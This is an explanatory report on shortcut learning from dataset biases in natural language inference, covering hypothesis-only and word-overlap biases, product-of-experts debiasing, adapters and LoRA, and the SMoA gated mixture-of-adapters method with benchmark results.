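# Mixtures of adapters against multiple dataset biases in language models

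## Dataset biases, shortcuts and adapters

The datasets used to train language models often contain accidental patterns that predict the right answer. A model that relies on such a pattern does well on similar data but fails where the pattern no longer holds. Some remedies train small modules, called adapters, that are dedicated to these patterns, and leave most of the model's weights unchanged. Several adapters working together are called a mixture of adapters. Much of this research uses natural language inference (NLI), in which a system decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open.

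The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", and BERT, a 2018 language model still used as a test bed, gets 100% of pairs of this form right. Swapping the two nouns in the premise makes the judge the payer, so the hypothesis no longer follows, but BERT still answers "entailment" and its accuracy on these pairs is 0%. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which reports this comparison, suggests that BERT answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis.

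A dataset bias (or artefact) is an accidental pattern in training data that predicts the label without being part of the task. A shortcut is the rule that a model learns from such a bias. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) formally defines a bias as a spurious pair of an attribute a and a label y for which P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. This definition also covers legitimate clues, so somebody still has to judge which patterns belong to the task. A pattern in the data also does not prove that a model uses it. In MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present as when it is absent, but only experiments on BERT can show whether that model relies on the word.

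### Three kinds of bias

*SMoA* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the biases of language-understanding datasets into three kinds: single words tied to a label, labels predictable from part of the input, and overlap between two sentences.

The association between "never" and contradiction is a single-word bias that comes from how people made the data. For MNLI and its predecessor SNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) identified habits that this task produced. To contradict a premise, workers often negated something, so "nobody", "no" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. To write a hypothesis that might or might not be true, they added a purpose or a cause, so "because" became a sign of the neutral label.

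Together, such habits create partial-input bias, which in NLI means that a classifier can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses without their premises. It correctly labelled 67% of SNLI's test pairs and about 53% of MNLI's, where always guessing the most common label would score 34 to 35%. Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not help much. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in NLI data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's data also did much better on other models' data than on SNLI, which suggests that different models produce similar clues.

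The example of the judge and the actor illustrates overlap bias. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The correct label is "entailment" for 2,158 of these pairs and not for the other 261.

These kinds of bias overlap. A classifier given only the hypothesis relies largely on single words in it, so a remedy for one of these two biases may well affect the other. This overlap matters later in the report, when a method appears to help with a bias it was not trained on.

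Deleting the examples that show a bias can skew a dataset in a new direction. Gururangan and colleagues point out that such examples are skewed only as a collection, and that the bias does not make any single one wrong. If a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, and a model can learn that pattern instead. This is one reason to work on the model as well as on the data.

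### Adversarial sets

An adversarial set consists of examples chosen or written so that a given shortcut gives the wrong answer or no help. McCoy and colleagues generated theirs, called HANS, from templates. It has 30,000 sentence pairs, all with high overlap, half of them entailed and half not. Gururangan and colleagues selected theirs from existing test data, keeping the pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. People can also write examples to fool a model, though this doesn't identify which shortcut makes an example hard. For Adversarial NLI, according to *Lost in Inference* (2024), annotators wrote hypotheses meant to fool a particular system, and human validators then rechecked the ones that succeeded.

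BERT scored 84% on MNLI's test set. On the HANS pairs where overlap misleads, its accuracy was between 4% and 16%, depending on the type of overlap, compared with 50% for random guessing. The sentences are somewhat hard for people too, and crowd workers averaged 76%. But they did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so they were probably not relying on overlap.

The ordinary test set can miss a failure this large because it measures in-domain accuracy, meaning accuracy on test data drawn the same way as the training data. On such data, a shortcut scores as well as the real skill wherever both give the right answer. On MNLI's high-overlap training pairs, the rule "overlap means entailment" is right 89% of the time. The exceptions are so rare that, if the test data had the same make-up, a model that got them all wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point in overall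 accuracy. The partial-input bias is easier to see because it affects far more examples. The best of the three pre-BERT systems that Gururangan and colleagues retrained scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, with 93.4% on the pairs a hypothesis-only classifier can solve and 72.7% on the rest.

Larger, much more capable models than BERT can still score below chance on the misleading cases after ordinary fine-tuning (further training). *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, after fine-tuning on 1,000 MNLI examples. It scored 92% on MNLI and 99.9% on the entailed half of HANS, but 39.2% on the non-entailed half. Qwen 2.5 7B behaved similarly, scoring 45.1% on the non-entailed half. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and 1,000 examples is very little data, so we can't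 infer from these results how the strongest current systems would do.

The scores on both halves of an adversarial set have to be read together, since a model that always answered "not entailed" would get 100% on the non-entailed half of HANS. A set built around one shortcut also doesn't measure whether a model relies on others.

### Adapters and gates

An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a model whose original weights usually stay frozen during training. Freezing them keeps the original model intact, so one can store, swap or delete the adapter separately.

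The bottleneck adapter comes from Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*. Inside a language model each word (or piece of a word) is a vector of numbers, h, of some width d. The adapter does four things with it:

- projects h down to a much smaller width m,
- applies a nonlinear function f,
- projects the result back up to width d,
- adds it to the original h.

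Leaving out the constant terms, the adapter's output is h + W_up f(W_down h). If the projection matrices start near zero, the output starts near h, so the untrained adapter changes almost nothing. An adapter has 2md + d + m weights, where d is the width of the layer and m is the size of the bottleneck. With d = 768, as in the base version of BERT, and m = 64, that is 99,136 weights. Houlsby and colleagues put two such adapters in every layer. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, they reached an average score of 80.0, against 80.4 for retraining the whole model, while training 3.6% as many weights per task.

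LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adjusts a weight matrix rather than the vectors. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) replaces a frozen matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension r, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. B starts at zero, so this adapter also has no effect at first. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, and a rank-8 LoRA for it has 2 × 8 × 768 = 12,288, about 2% as many.

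Because BA has the same shape as W, one can merge it into W by addition, which makes the model no slower, and subtract it later to recover W. A bottleneck adapter's nonlinear function prevents such merging, but one can still remove the adapter by skipping it.

Using adapters does not by itself remove bias. The Llama and Qwen models that fell below chance on HANS were trained with rank-8 LoRA adapters while their original weights stayed frozen, and the adapters learned the shortcut. An adapter's effect on bias depends on its training data and on what is done with it after training.

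A model with several adapters needs a way to select which of them act on a given input. The usual method is a mixture of experts, in which several modules sit side by side and a small trainable function, called the gate, sets how much each one contributes for each input. A sparse gate uses only the few highest-scoring modules.

### Correcting and absorbing adapters

Adapters can fight a bias in two opposite ways.

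A correcting adapter counteracts a shortcut that the model has already learned. Researchers train it on examples where the shortcut fails and keep it in place when the model is used. An absorbing adapter captures the bias while the rest of the system learns the task, and researchers remove it before the model is used.

The absorbing design sounds paradoxical, but the reasoning is straightforward. Training changes weights in order to reduce error. If one part of the system already predicts whatever the bias predicts, the remaining parts have less error to remove by learning the bias again. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, apply this in its plainest form. They work with data that teaches a desired trait and, by accident, an undesired one. First they train a LoRA on separate data that shows only the undesired trait. Then they freeze it and attach it while a second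 LoRA learns from the mixed data. Finally they throw the first one away. (Training against a bias-only model, one that can see or learn only the shortcut, rests on much the same reasoning without needing adapters.)

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that trains the absorbing adapter alongside the one that will be kept, instead of preparing it in advance. When a monitor flags an example as bad behaviour, only the absorbing adapter learns from it. *Preventing Shortcuts in Adapter Training via Providing the Shortcuts* (2025) applies the idea to image generators, where a temporary module accounts for a factor such as pose during training so that the permanent adapter doesn't have to.

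Removing the adapter and running the adversarial set again distinguishes the designs. A lower score means the adapter was correcting a shortcut that remains in the frozen model, while a higher score means the adapter was absorbing the shortcut.

A correcting adapter needs examples that contradict the shortcut, which a biased dataset lacks. An absorbing adapter instead needs examples that display the bias, or a detector for them, which may be easier to get. However, some of the bias can leak into the weights that stay, and some of the wanted skill can end up in the adapter and be lost when it is removed.

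SMoA, the debiasing method best known as a "mixture of adapters", uses correcting adapters. Liu and colleagues fine-tune a model on ordinary data, freeze it, insert the adapters, train them on a mixture of adversarial sets, and keep them all in the model. Because the adapters train on adversarial sets, they capture the patterns of the counterexamples. People often describe the reverse, with each adapter absorbing one bias, and the abstract of the SMoA paper invites that reading where it says that sub-adapters "capture specific pattern from the training data".

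### What "generalises" can mean

A claim that a debiasing method generalises may mean that it works on new examples of a bias it was trained on, on a new dataset with the same bias, or on a bias that played no part in training. It may also mean only that accuracy on ordinary data has not fallen. Success on one of these is weak evidence for the next. In an experiment without adapters, McCoy and colleagues showed how much these results can differ. They added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI's training data and retrained BERT.

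After this training, BERT scored 100% on new examples of the same bias in every part of HANS. When they held back some sentence types from the added data, results on those types varied. On one withheld type, non-entailed pairs with a relative clause on the subject, accuracy still rose from 1% to 93%. On entailed passives, such as the judge-and-actor pair, it fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still contained non-entailed passives, so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

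For a new dataset with the same bias, they used comparisons of the form "X is not more nasty than Y", with X and Y swapped in the hypothesis. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

Biases that a model was not trained against are the hardest to handle, and training against one bias can reduce accuracy on tests for others. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained BERT specifically against word overlap. Accuracy rose from 63.8% to 71.0% on HANS but fell from 73.9% to 70.1% on a test set that targets giveaway patterns in the hypothesis. The size of that drop is uncertain because the set has only about 370 examples, but accuracy also fell by about a point on each of three other adversarial sets.

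Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data did not reduce BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples, which was 84.4% with the pairs and 84.1% without them. But it lowered the accuracy of a simpler model that ignores word order from 72.4% to 66.0%.

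## Training against several bias-only models at once

Earlier methods from 2019 and 2020 used a separate model, instead of an adapter, to learn the shortcut. The reasoning is the same as for absorbing adapters.

Three groups developed the method at about the same time. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (*Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, 2019) first train a bias-only model, then hold it fixed while they train the main model alongside it. He, Zha and Wang (*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, 2019) also train the bias-only model first, then fit the main model to whatever the bias-only model fails to predict. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, 2019) train both models together, but stop the bias-only model's error from changing any weights the two share. All three use only the main model at test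 time.

### The product of experts

The usual way to join the two models is a product of experts, which multiplies their probabilities. For one training example, let m_k be the main model's logit (raw score) for label k, and let b_k be the probability that the bias-only model gives that label. Training then takes three steps:

- add log b_k to the main model's log-probability for each label k,
- apply softmax, which turns the sums into combined probabilities q_k that add up to 1,
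- compute the cross-entropy loss L = −log q_y, where y is the correct label.

Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from each of them, and softmax ignores a constant shift. So q = softmax(m + log b), and the loss written out is L = −m_y − log b_y + log Σ_k exp(m_k + log b_k). The derivative of the last term with respect to m_k is q_k, and the first term contributes −1 when k is the correct label. The gradient on the main model's logits is therefore

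∂L/∂m_k = q_k − 1[k = y],

or the combined prediction minus the label. Ordinary training has the same gradient with the main model's own probability in place of q_k.

Suppose there are three labels and the main model gives each a probability of 1/3. In ordinary training, the gradient on the correct logit is 0.33 − 1 = −0.67, where the minus sign means that training raises the logit. If the bias-only model gives the correct label 0.9, the gradient shrinks to −0.10, and the main model learns little from the example. If the bias-only model instead gives the correct label 0.05 and a wrong label 0.9, the gradient on the correct logit grows to −0.95. The gradient on the wrong logit also grows, from +0.33 to +0.90, so training pushes the main model hard away from the answer that the shortcut suggests. An uninformative bias-only model gives every label 1/3 and leaves the gradients unchanged.

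A simpler alternative multiplies each example's loss by 1 − b_y. This can only shrink a gradient, and the weight doesn't depend on how the bias-only model spreads its probability over the wrong labels. Clark and colleagues built a case where this matters by adding to each MNLI hypothesis a token that nearly always ruled out one label without indicating which of the other two was correct. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so all the weights were nearly equal. With the token randomised at test time, accuracy was 68.1% after ordinary training, 70.4% after reweighting and 77.3% after training with the product. Training without the bias gave 78.9%.

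The product is justified probabilistically if the biased features and the rest of the example are independent given the correct label. In that case, P(label | example) is proportional to P(label | rest) × P(label | biased features) / P(label). Dividing by P(label) makes no difference when the labels are equally common. The bias-only model supplies P(label | biased features), which leaves the main model to supply P(label | rest).

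When the assumption fails, the main model can overcorrect. In another test, Clark and colleagues added a second token that showed whether the first was informative or random. When the first token was marked as random, an unbiased model would give the label it suggested an average probability of 33%, but the main model's average was 22.5%. The main model had learned to cancel the bias-only model's contribution, and kept doing so after that model was removed. To correct this, they multiplied log b by g(x), which works much like the gate in a mixture of adapters, and the average rose to 34.5%. But on some real datasets g(x) shrank towards zero, which switched the bias-only model off. An added penalty prevented this, but they had to choose its strength on the test set because they had no other data with a similar shift.

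### Countering two biases together

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used one bias-only model for the hypothesis-only bias and another for the overlap bias that HANS tests. HANS tests the general overlap shortcut and two increasingly narrow versions of it:

- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. By this rule "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
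- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in it. By this rule "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

McCoy and colleagues found that MNLI's training data supports the narrower rules even more strongly than the general one. The subsequence rule has 1,274 pairs for it and 72 against, and the constituent rule has 1,004 for it and 58 against. BERT's errors also varied a lot within each rule. It correctly rejected 49% of the hypotheses that repeated an "if" clause, but none of those that repeated the main clause next to it.

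Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, who call the overlap bias "syntactic", gave their model of it one yes-or-no feature for each of these three rules. They also gave it the proportion of shared words and some measures of similarity between the two sentences. They avoided training a single classifier on all the biased features because it might have learned relations between them.

They combined the separate models in two ways. The joint product adds the log-probabilities, so q = softmax(m + log b¹ + log b²), where b¹ and b² are the bias-only models' predictions. Debiased focal loss, a stronger form of reweighting, averages the bias-only models' predictions and multiplies the loss by (1 − b_y)², so an example whose correct label has an average probability of 0.9 keeps 1% of its weight. The table gives the accuracy of BERT after training on MNLI. The hard set contains the MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only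 classifier gets wrong.

| Bias countered | Method | MNLI | Hard set | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 84.53 | 77.55 | 61.88 |
| Hypothesis-only | Product | 84.85 | 79.23 | 60.43 |
| Hypothesis-only | Focal loss | 84.85 | 78.92 | 60.63 |
| Syntactic | Product | 84.55 | 77.90 | 66.31 |
| Syntactic | Focal loss | 84.30 | 77.66 | 69.26 |
| Both | Product | 84.39 | 78.61 | 68.04 |
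| Both | Focal loss | 84.49 | 78.36 | 69.10 |

Countering the hypothesis-only bias raised accuracy on the hard set by up to 1.7 points but lowered it on HANS by up to 1.5. HANS accuracy after ordinary training had a standard deviation of 1.9 points over four runs, so the drop may be noise, but there is no sign of a benefit on HANS. Countering the syntactic bias raised accuracy on HANS by 4.4 to 7.4 points and on the hard set by less than half a point.

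Joint training with the product of experts improved accuracy by 1.1 points on the hard set, compared with 1.7 from separate training, and by 6.2 points on HANS, more than training against the syntactic bias alone. Accuracy on MNLI barely changed. So one model can be made more robust to two biases at once, at least when each has its own bias-only model. The HANS gain is little evidence of robustness to unforeseen biases, because the features used to model the syntactic bias came from the paper that introduced HANS.

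In a separate experiment, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on 12 other datasets. Debiasing raised accuracy by 0.2 to 3.8 points on ten of them. On the two MNLI sets, whose biases resemble SNLI's, accuracy stayed level or fell by up to 0.8 points. However, they tuned the debiasing strength on development data from each target dataset. A helpful setting therefore existed for those ten datasets, but a user with no data from the target would have to guess it.

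### Three biases and a wider benchmark

Testing on two adversarial sets can't show whether a remedy has made a third problem worse. Liu and colleagues therefore collected seven groups of tests in their 2020 study of debiasing strategies, and SMoA's adapters were later evaluated on them. In the groups' names, PI stands for partial input, IS for inter-sentence, LI for logical inference and ST for stress test.

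- PI-CD is the adversarial set of Gururangan and colleagues, with about 3,200 SNLI pairs.
- PI-SP has about 370 MNLI pairs in which surface patterns point to the wrong label. It comes from another 2020 paper by a group led by the same first author.
- IS-SD is HANS.
- IS-CS has about 650 pairs that Nie and colleagues (2019) selected because single words and word pairs are misleading in them.
- LI-LI tests word relations such as antonyms, with about 9,900 pairs from Naik and colleagues (2018) and Glockner and colleagues (2018).
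- LI-TS swaps premise and hypothesis in about 9,800 MNLI pairs, an idea from Wang and colleagues (2019) and Minervini and Riedel (2018). A contradiction must remain one after the swap, and any other pair must not become one.
- ST is a set of stress tests by Naik and colleagues (2018), with misspellings or irrelevant additions such as "and true is true".

Liu and colleagues modified the method of Clark and colleagues to counter three biases. They call the method a mixture of experts, although most of its variants have no gate. One bias-only model used word overlap. A second used only the hypothesis and labelled 60.4% of MNLI pairs correctly. A third used only sentence lengths and reached 41.3%, about six points better than always choosing the most common label.

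The three combinations tested were AddProduct, MixWeight and BestEnsemble. AddProduct adds all the log-probabilities, exactly as the joint product does. MixWeight multiplies the example weights 1 − b_y from the three bias-only models. BestEnsemble uses reweighting to train a separate BERT model against each bias, then combines the three models. The table shows accuracy, except that the average over other datasets includes one correlation score. ST-LM is the stress test for mismatched sentence length.

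| Test | Ordinary BERT | AddProduct | MixWeight | BestEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-CD | 72.2 | 71.3 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| PI-SP | 73.9 | 70.4 | 71.7 | 73.9 |
| IS-SD (HANS) | 63.8 | 61.5 | 54.6 | 72.5 |
| IS-CS | 65.4 | 68.9 | 65.4 | 64.9 |
| LI-LI | 85.6 | 88.4 | 86.8 | 87.7 |
| LI-TS | 82.6 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 84.5 |
| ST-LM | 82.2 | 79.9 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| Other NLI datasets, average | 58.0 | 55.9 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
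| MNLI | 83.5 | 81.2 | 84.0 | 84.5 |

With AddProduct, accuracy on HANS fell below that of ordinary BERT, although the product against word overlap alone had raised it to 71.0%. Liu and colleagues conclude that removing several NLI biases at once is hard. This seems to conflict with the experiments of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, where the joint product succeeded using the same formula.

The sentence-length model is the most likely cause. When it was the only bias-only model in the product of experts, it lowered accuracy to 59.5% on HANS and 80.9% on MNLI. But the two studies also differ in their hypothesis-only models and in whether they train the bias-only models beforehand, so the cause isn't certain.

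Overlap between biases may make the problem worse, because adding log-probabilities treats each bias-only model as independent evidence. If two models each assign probability 0.9 to the correct label and 0.05 to each of the other two, their normalized product assigns the correct label 0.994. The gradient for an undecided main model then shrinks from −0.10 with one bias-only model to −0.006 with both. That reduction is appropriate if the models rely on separate clues, but if both rely on the same word, the product counts that word twice and nearly removes the example from training.

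BestEnsemble did best on HANS and never scored more than half a point below ordinary BERT. It keeps the three remedies in separate models, which avoids conflicts during training but requires running three copies of BERT. The comparison includes no ensemble of three ordinary BERTs, so some of BestEnsemble's advantage may come simply from combining models.

A stronger base model helped more than any of these combinations. RoBERTa-large, a larger and better-trained relative of BERT, reached 80.0% on HANS with ordinary training on MNLI. More varied data also helped the smaller RoBERTa-base, which rose from 72.0% to 77.0% on HANS when Liu and colleagues trained it on four NLI datasets instead of MNLI alone.

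### Learning less from biased examples

Examples that fit a bias are correctly labelled, and most of them also contain evidence of the real task. Clark and colleagues point out that shrinking the gradient on these examples means the main model no longer needs to solve them, which in effect reduces the amount of training data. They would prefer a method that blocks the shortcut but still requires the model to solve the example some other way.

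Debiasing can greatly reduce accuracy on the ordinary test set when the main model is weak. For InferSent, a sentence encoder older than BERT, the focal loss of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised accuracy on SNLI's hard set from 68.9% to 73.1% but lowered it on the ordinary test set from 84.2% to 73.5%. With the same loss, BERT gained 2.5 points on the hard set and lost one point on the ordinary test set.

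Adding biases makes the problem worse, because more examples then fit at least one of them. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, measured this in question answering, where a system finds the answer in a passage. They trained four bias models, including one given no question and one given only the question word ("who", "when" and so on). Depending on the dataset, at least one of the four answered 32% to 75% of the training examples correctly, and all four were right on 1% to 23%.

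Their solution reduces an example's influence only when every bias model answers it correctly. For each bias model k, they multiply two numbers:

- β_k, the probability that the model gives the right answer, or zero if it prefers another answer,
- 1 − (accuracy of bias model k) / (accuracy of a normally trained model), which is small for a bias that runs through most of the dataset.

The smallest of the four products becomes the example's bias weight. The final model then learns to imitate a normally trained teacher model's probabilities, which Wu and colleagues flatten on examples with a high bias weight.

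They trained BERT on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and tested it on six other datasets without tuning on them. The average score on those six rose from 34.0% to 36.4%, and the score on Natural Questions rose by 1.3 points. Averaging the four bias models in a focal loss, as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues do, raised the average on the other datasets by only 0.4 points. Countering the overlap bias alone raised that average by 0.3 points but lowered the Natural Questions score by 5.3.

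This is better evidence of generalisation than a gain on HANS, because nobody designed the six datasets around the four biases. But it's not clear how much of the gain comes from modelling several biases. Taking the smallest weight leaves at least three-quarters of the examples in Natural Questions unchanged, which may be part of why the method does well. Imitating a teacher also matters. When Wu and colleagues removed the teacher from a variant that reweights examples directly, the gain on other datasets disappeared. The benefit was smallest on a test set where the bias models scored well, since the shortcuts still worked there.

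### Recent work on SNLI

In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) trains ELECTRA-small, a main model with 14 million weights, against a single hypothesis-only model. Product-of-experts training gave 89.10% accuracy on SNLI, compared with 89.30% for ordinary training, and reduced the main model's agreement with the hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.00%.

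The training weights each example by roughly 1/c^1.5, where c is the highest probability that the hypothesis-only model gives to any label, right or wrong. Despite the title, it doesn't multiply probabilities. Examples on which the hypothesis-only model is confidently wrong are the most useful for unlearning a shortcut, but the training gives them less weight, whereas multiplying the probabilities would make their gradients larger.

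The agreement figures are also hard to interpret. Mathew reports the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. The higher figure can't be right for the same test set, because models that are correct on 57.7% and 89.1% of pairs must agree on at least 46.8%, which is more than the reported agreement. If the lower figure is right, a perfect main model would agree with the hypothesis-only model 45.8% of the time, and the debiased model shows no excess agreement. But 45.8% is low for SNLI, where the simple classifier of Gururangan and colleagues reached 67%. The hypothesis-only model may have missed much of the known bias, in which case neither the training nor the agreement measurement accounted for it.

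On 150 SNLI pairs with negation and high word overlap, the debiased model scored 82.7% and the ordinary one 78.9%, a difference of about six pairs. The study counters only one bias, so it adds little evidence about training against several at once.

Hypothesis-only models are still useful for measuring bias in much larger systems. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests eight large language models on 368 newly written NLI items, which the models can't have seen in training. When the researchers corrupted the input, all eight kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style than on items without MNLI's clues. The researchers recommend publishing a hypothesis-only analysis alongside any claim of robustness on NLI benchmarks.

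### Biases that someone must name

All these methods need a bias-only model, and building one usually requires knowing what the bias is. Researchers use a hypothesis-only model because they had already found that labels can be predicted from hypotheses alone, and they use overlap features because tests on HANS had shown that models rely on word overlap between premise and hypothesis. Each additional bias normally requires researchers to design and train another model, and to run it throughout the main model's training.

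Limiting what the bias-only model can learn loosens the first requirement. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) applied the product of experts to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training and tend to favour long ones. Their main model had seven billion weights and their bias-only model had 560 million. They added random noise to the bias-only model's input so that it could pick up length but little meaning, and discarded that model before using the reward model. The bias-only model didn't need a length feature, but the researchers still designed the method knowing that length was the problem. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) likewise objects that most such methods handle one bias, which researchers have to identify first.

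Training against several biases does not always require a separate model for each one. Ravuru and Srivastava trained a single shallow bias-only model on several yes-or-no features, which a language model had proposed and automatic tests had filtered. Using this model in a product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 63.8% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.0%. The BERT result varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about four points.

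The same approach did less well on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, many of which mention a demographic group. The product raised BERT's lowest accuracy across combinations of group and label from 59.0% to 66.0%. Retraining only BERT's final layer, on data balanced for the same features, raised it to 71.8%. On MNLI, the product did better, and retraining the final layer did not improve robustness.

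## SMoA: a gated mixture of adapters on a frozen model

SMoA, short for Sparse Mixture-of-Adapters, lets a model learn shortcuts and corrects it afterwards, rather than preventing it from learning them. It freezes the model and adds groups of adapters that make the corrections. Liu, Yan and colleagues at Harvard and the Chinese technology company Baidu developed the method and presented it in 2023 at a workshop on trustworthy language processing.

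The goal of SMoA is a single model that does at least as well on each adversarial set as a model tuned for that set alone, and that runs more efficiently than an ensemble. SMoA treats several biases much like several tasks. Earlier work on multi-task learning, such as AdapterFusion (2021), had already combined adapters from different tasks in one model.

### Training on counterexamples

The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues train RoBERTa-base on MNLI, which gives it the usual shortcuts. They then freeze its weights, insert the adapters and train only these, for five epochs, on a mixture of three adversarial sets:

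- HARD (40,500 pairs) counters hypothesis-only bias. It contains MNLI pairs that a larger model, RoBERTa-large, got wrong when it saw only the hypothesis.
- LLS (37,065 pairs) counters single-word bias. It contains MNLI pairs without any word tied to a label. A word counts as tied if it occurs at least three times and one label accounts for at least 38.5% of its occurrences, where an even split would give 33.3%.
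- HANS (3,261 pairs) counters overlap bias. These pairs come from a training set that McCoy and colleagues released alongside the HANS test.

The HANS pairs have only two labels, entailed and not entailed, but the model predicts one of three. Liu and colleagues therefore used a large fine-tuned model to relabel the non-entailed pairs as neutral or contradiction, and dropped the pairs it misclassified as entailment. This probably removed the hardest counterexamples from the training data, since even the large model got them wrong.

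HARD and LLS consist of pairs from the first stage, so about 96% of the second-stage data is repeated. Liu and colleagues selected these pairs because a shortcut gives the wrong answer on them or doesn't help.

The loss adds up the errors on the m adversarial sets:

L = Σᵢ L(ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾, y⁽ⁱ⁾), for i = 1 to m,

where ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾ stands for the model's predictions on set i and y⁽ⁱ⁾ for the correct labels. No term assigns a sub-adapter (one member of a group) to a bias, and the gates receive no information about which set an example came from. If a sub-adapter specialises in one bias, that specialisation has to emerge during training.

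### Choosing two of five sub-adapters

RoBERTa-base has 12 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. SMoA places a group of sub-adapters and a gate after each of these 24 blocks. For m adversarial sets, where m is more than two, Liu and colleagues use 2m − 1 sub-adapters per group, so three sets require five. They do not derive this rule. Two sub-adapters in each group are active at a time.

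Let x be the output of the preceding block, and let W_g be the gate's trainable matrix. The gate computes

G(x) = softmax(topK(xW_g, k)),

in three steps:

- multiply x by W_g, which gives one score per sub-adapter,
- keep the k highest scores and set the others to −∞,
- apply softmax to get the weights, which are zero for the sub-adapters not kept.

The group's output is Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ aᵢ(x), where aᵢ(x) is the output of sub-adapter i.

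Suppose the five scores are 2.0, 0.5, 1.0, −1.0 and 0.0. With k = 2, the gate keeps the first and the third. Since e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, their weights are 7.39/10.11 ≈ 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 ≈ 0.27, and the output is 0.73a₁(x) + 0.27a₃(x). A gate without the top-k step would use all five sub-adapters, with weights of about 0.56, 0.13, 0.21, 0.03 and 0.08.

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced top-k gating to save computation. Top-k gating makes the output jump when the ranking changes. In the example, raising the second score from 0.99 to 1.01 would replace the third sub-adapter with the second. Shazeer and colleagues considered such jumps worrying in theory but found them harmless in practice.

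They also point out that ordinary gradient descent can train the gate if k is greater than 1. If only one sub-adapter is active, its weight is always 1, so no gradient reaches the scores. With two, the derivative of the output with respect to the first score is G₁G₃(a₁ − a₃), which is about 0.20(a₁ − a₃) in the example. Training raises the first score if moving the output from a₃ towards a₁ would reduce the error. The three inactive sub-adapters receive no gradient from this input.

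A sub-adapter that starts with low scores may therefore never get much training. Shazeer and colleagues add random noise to the scores before the selection, so that lower-scoring experts are sometimes selected. SMoA's formula omits this noise, and its loss has no term that rewards balanced use of the sub-adapters. This is a known risk in larger mixtures. Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate* that earlier mixtures of experts sent most inputs to the same few experts until their designers added penalties against it.

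SMoA adds 4,611,000 trainable weights, or 3.57% of the enlarged model. That total exactly matches 120 bottleneck adapters of width 24 (37,656 weights each) plus 24 gates (3,845 weights each). It includes no weights for the output layer, which turns the final vectors into labels, so that layer must stay frozen too.

### Results with RoBERTa

Liu and colleagues tested SMoA on the benchmark described in the previous section. PI-CD and PI-SP target hypothesis-only bias, IS-SD is HANS, and IS-CS contains pairs with misleading words. LI-LI and LI-TS test logical inference, and ST combines several stress tests. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa-base after training on MNLI alone and after three versions of the second stage: retraining all the weights, training one ordinary adapter per block, and SMoA. In the last column, SMoA trains on MNLI and the adversarial sets together in a single stage.

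| Test | MNLI only | Full tuning | One adapter | SMoA | SMoA, single stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-CD | 75.87 | 75.22 | 76.17 | 75.44 | 76.44 |
| PI-SP | 79.51 | 83.29 | 83.02 | 84.37 | 81.67 |
| IS-SD (HANS) | 71.53 | 86.33 | 85.11 | 86.94 | 86.23 |
| IS-CS | 71.80 | 74.70 | 74.54 | 77.74 | 74.54 |
| LI-LI | 89.33 | 86.11 | 90.55 | 89.77 | 89.17 |
| LI-TS | 85.04 | 85.53 | 85.70 | 85.70 | 85.36 |
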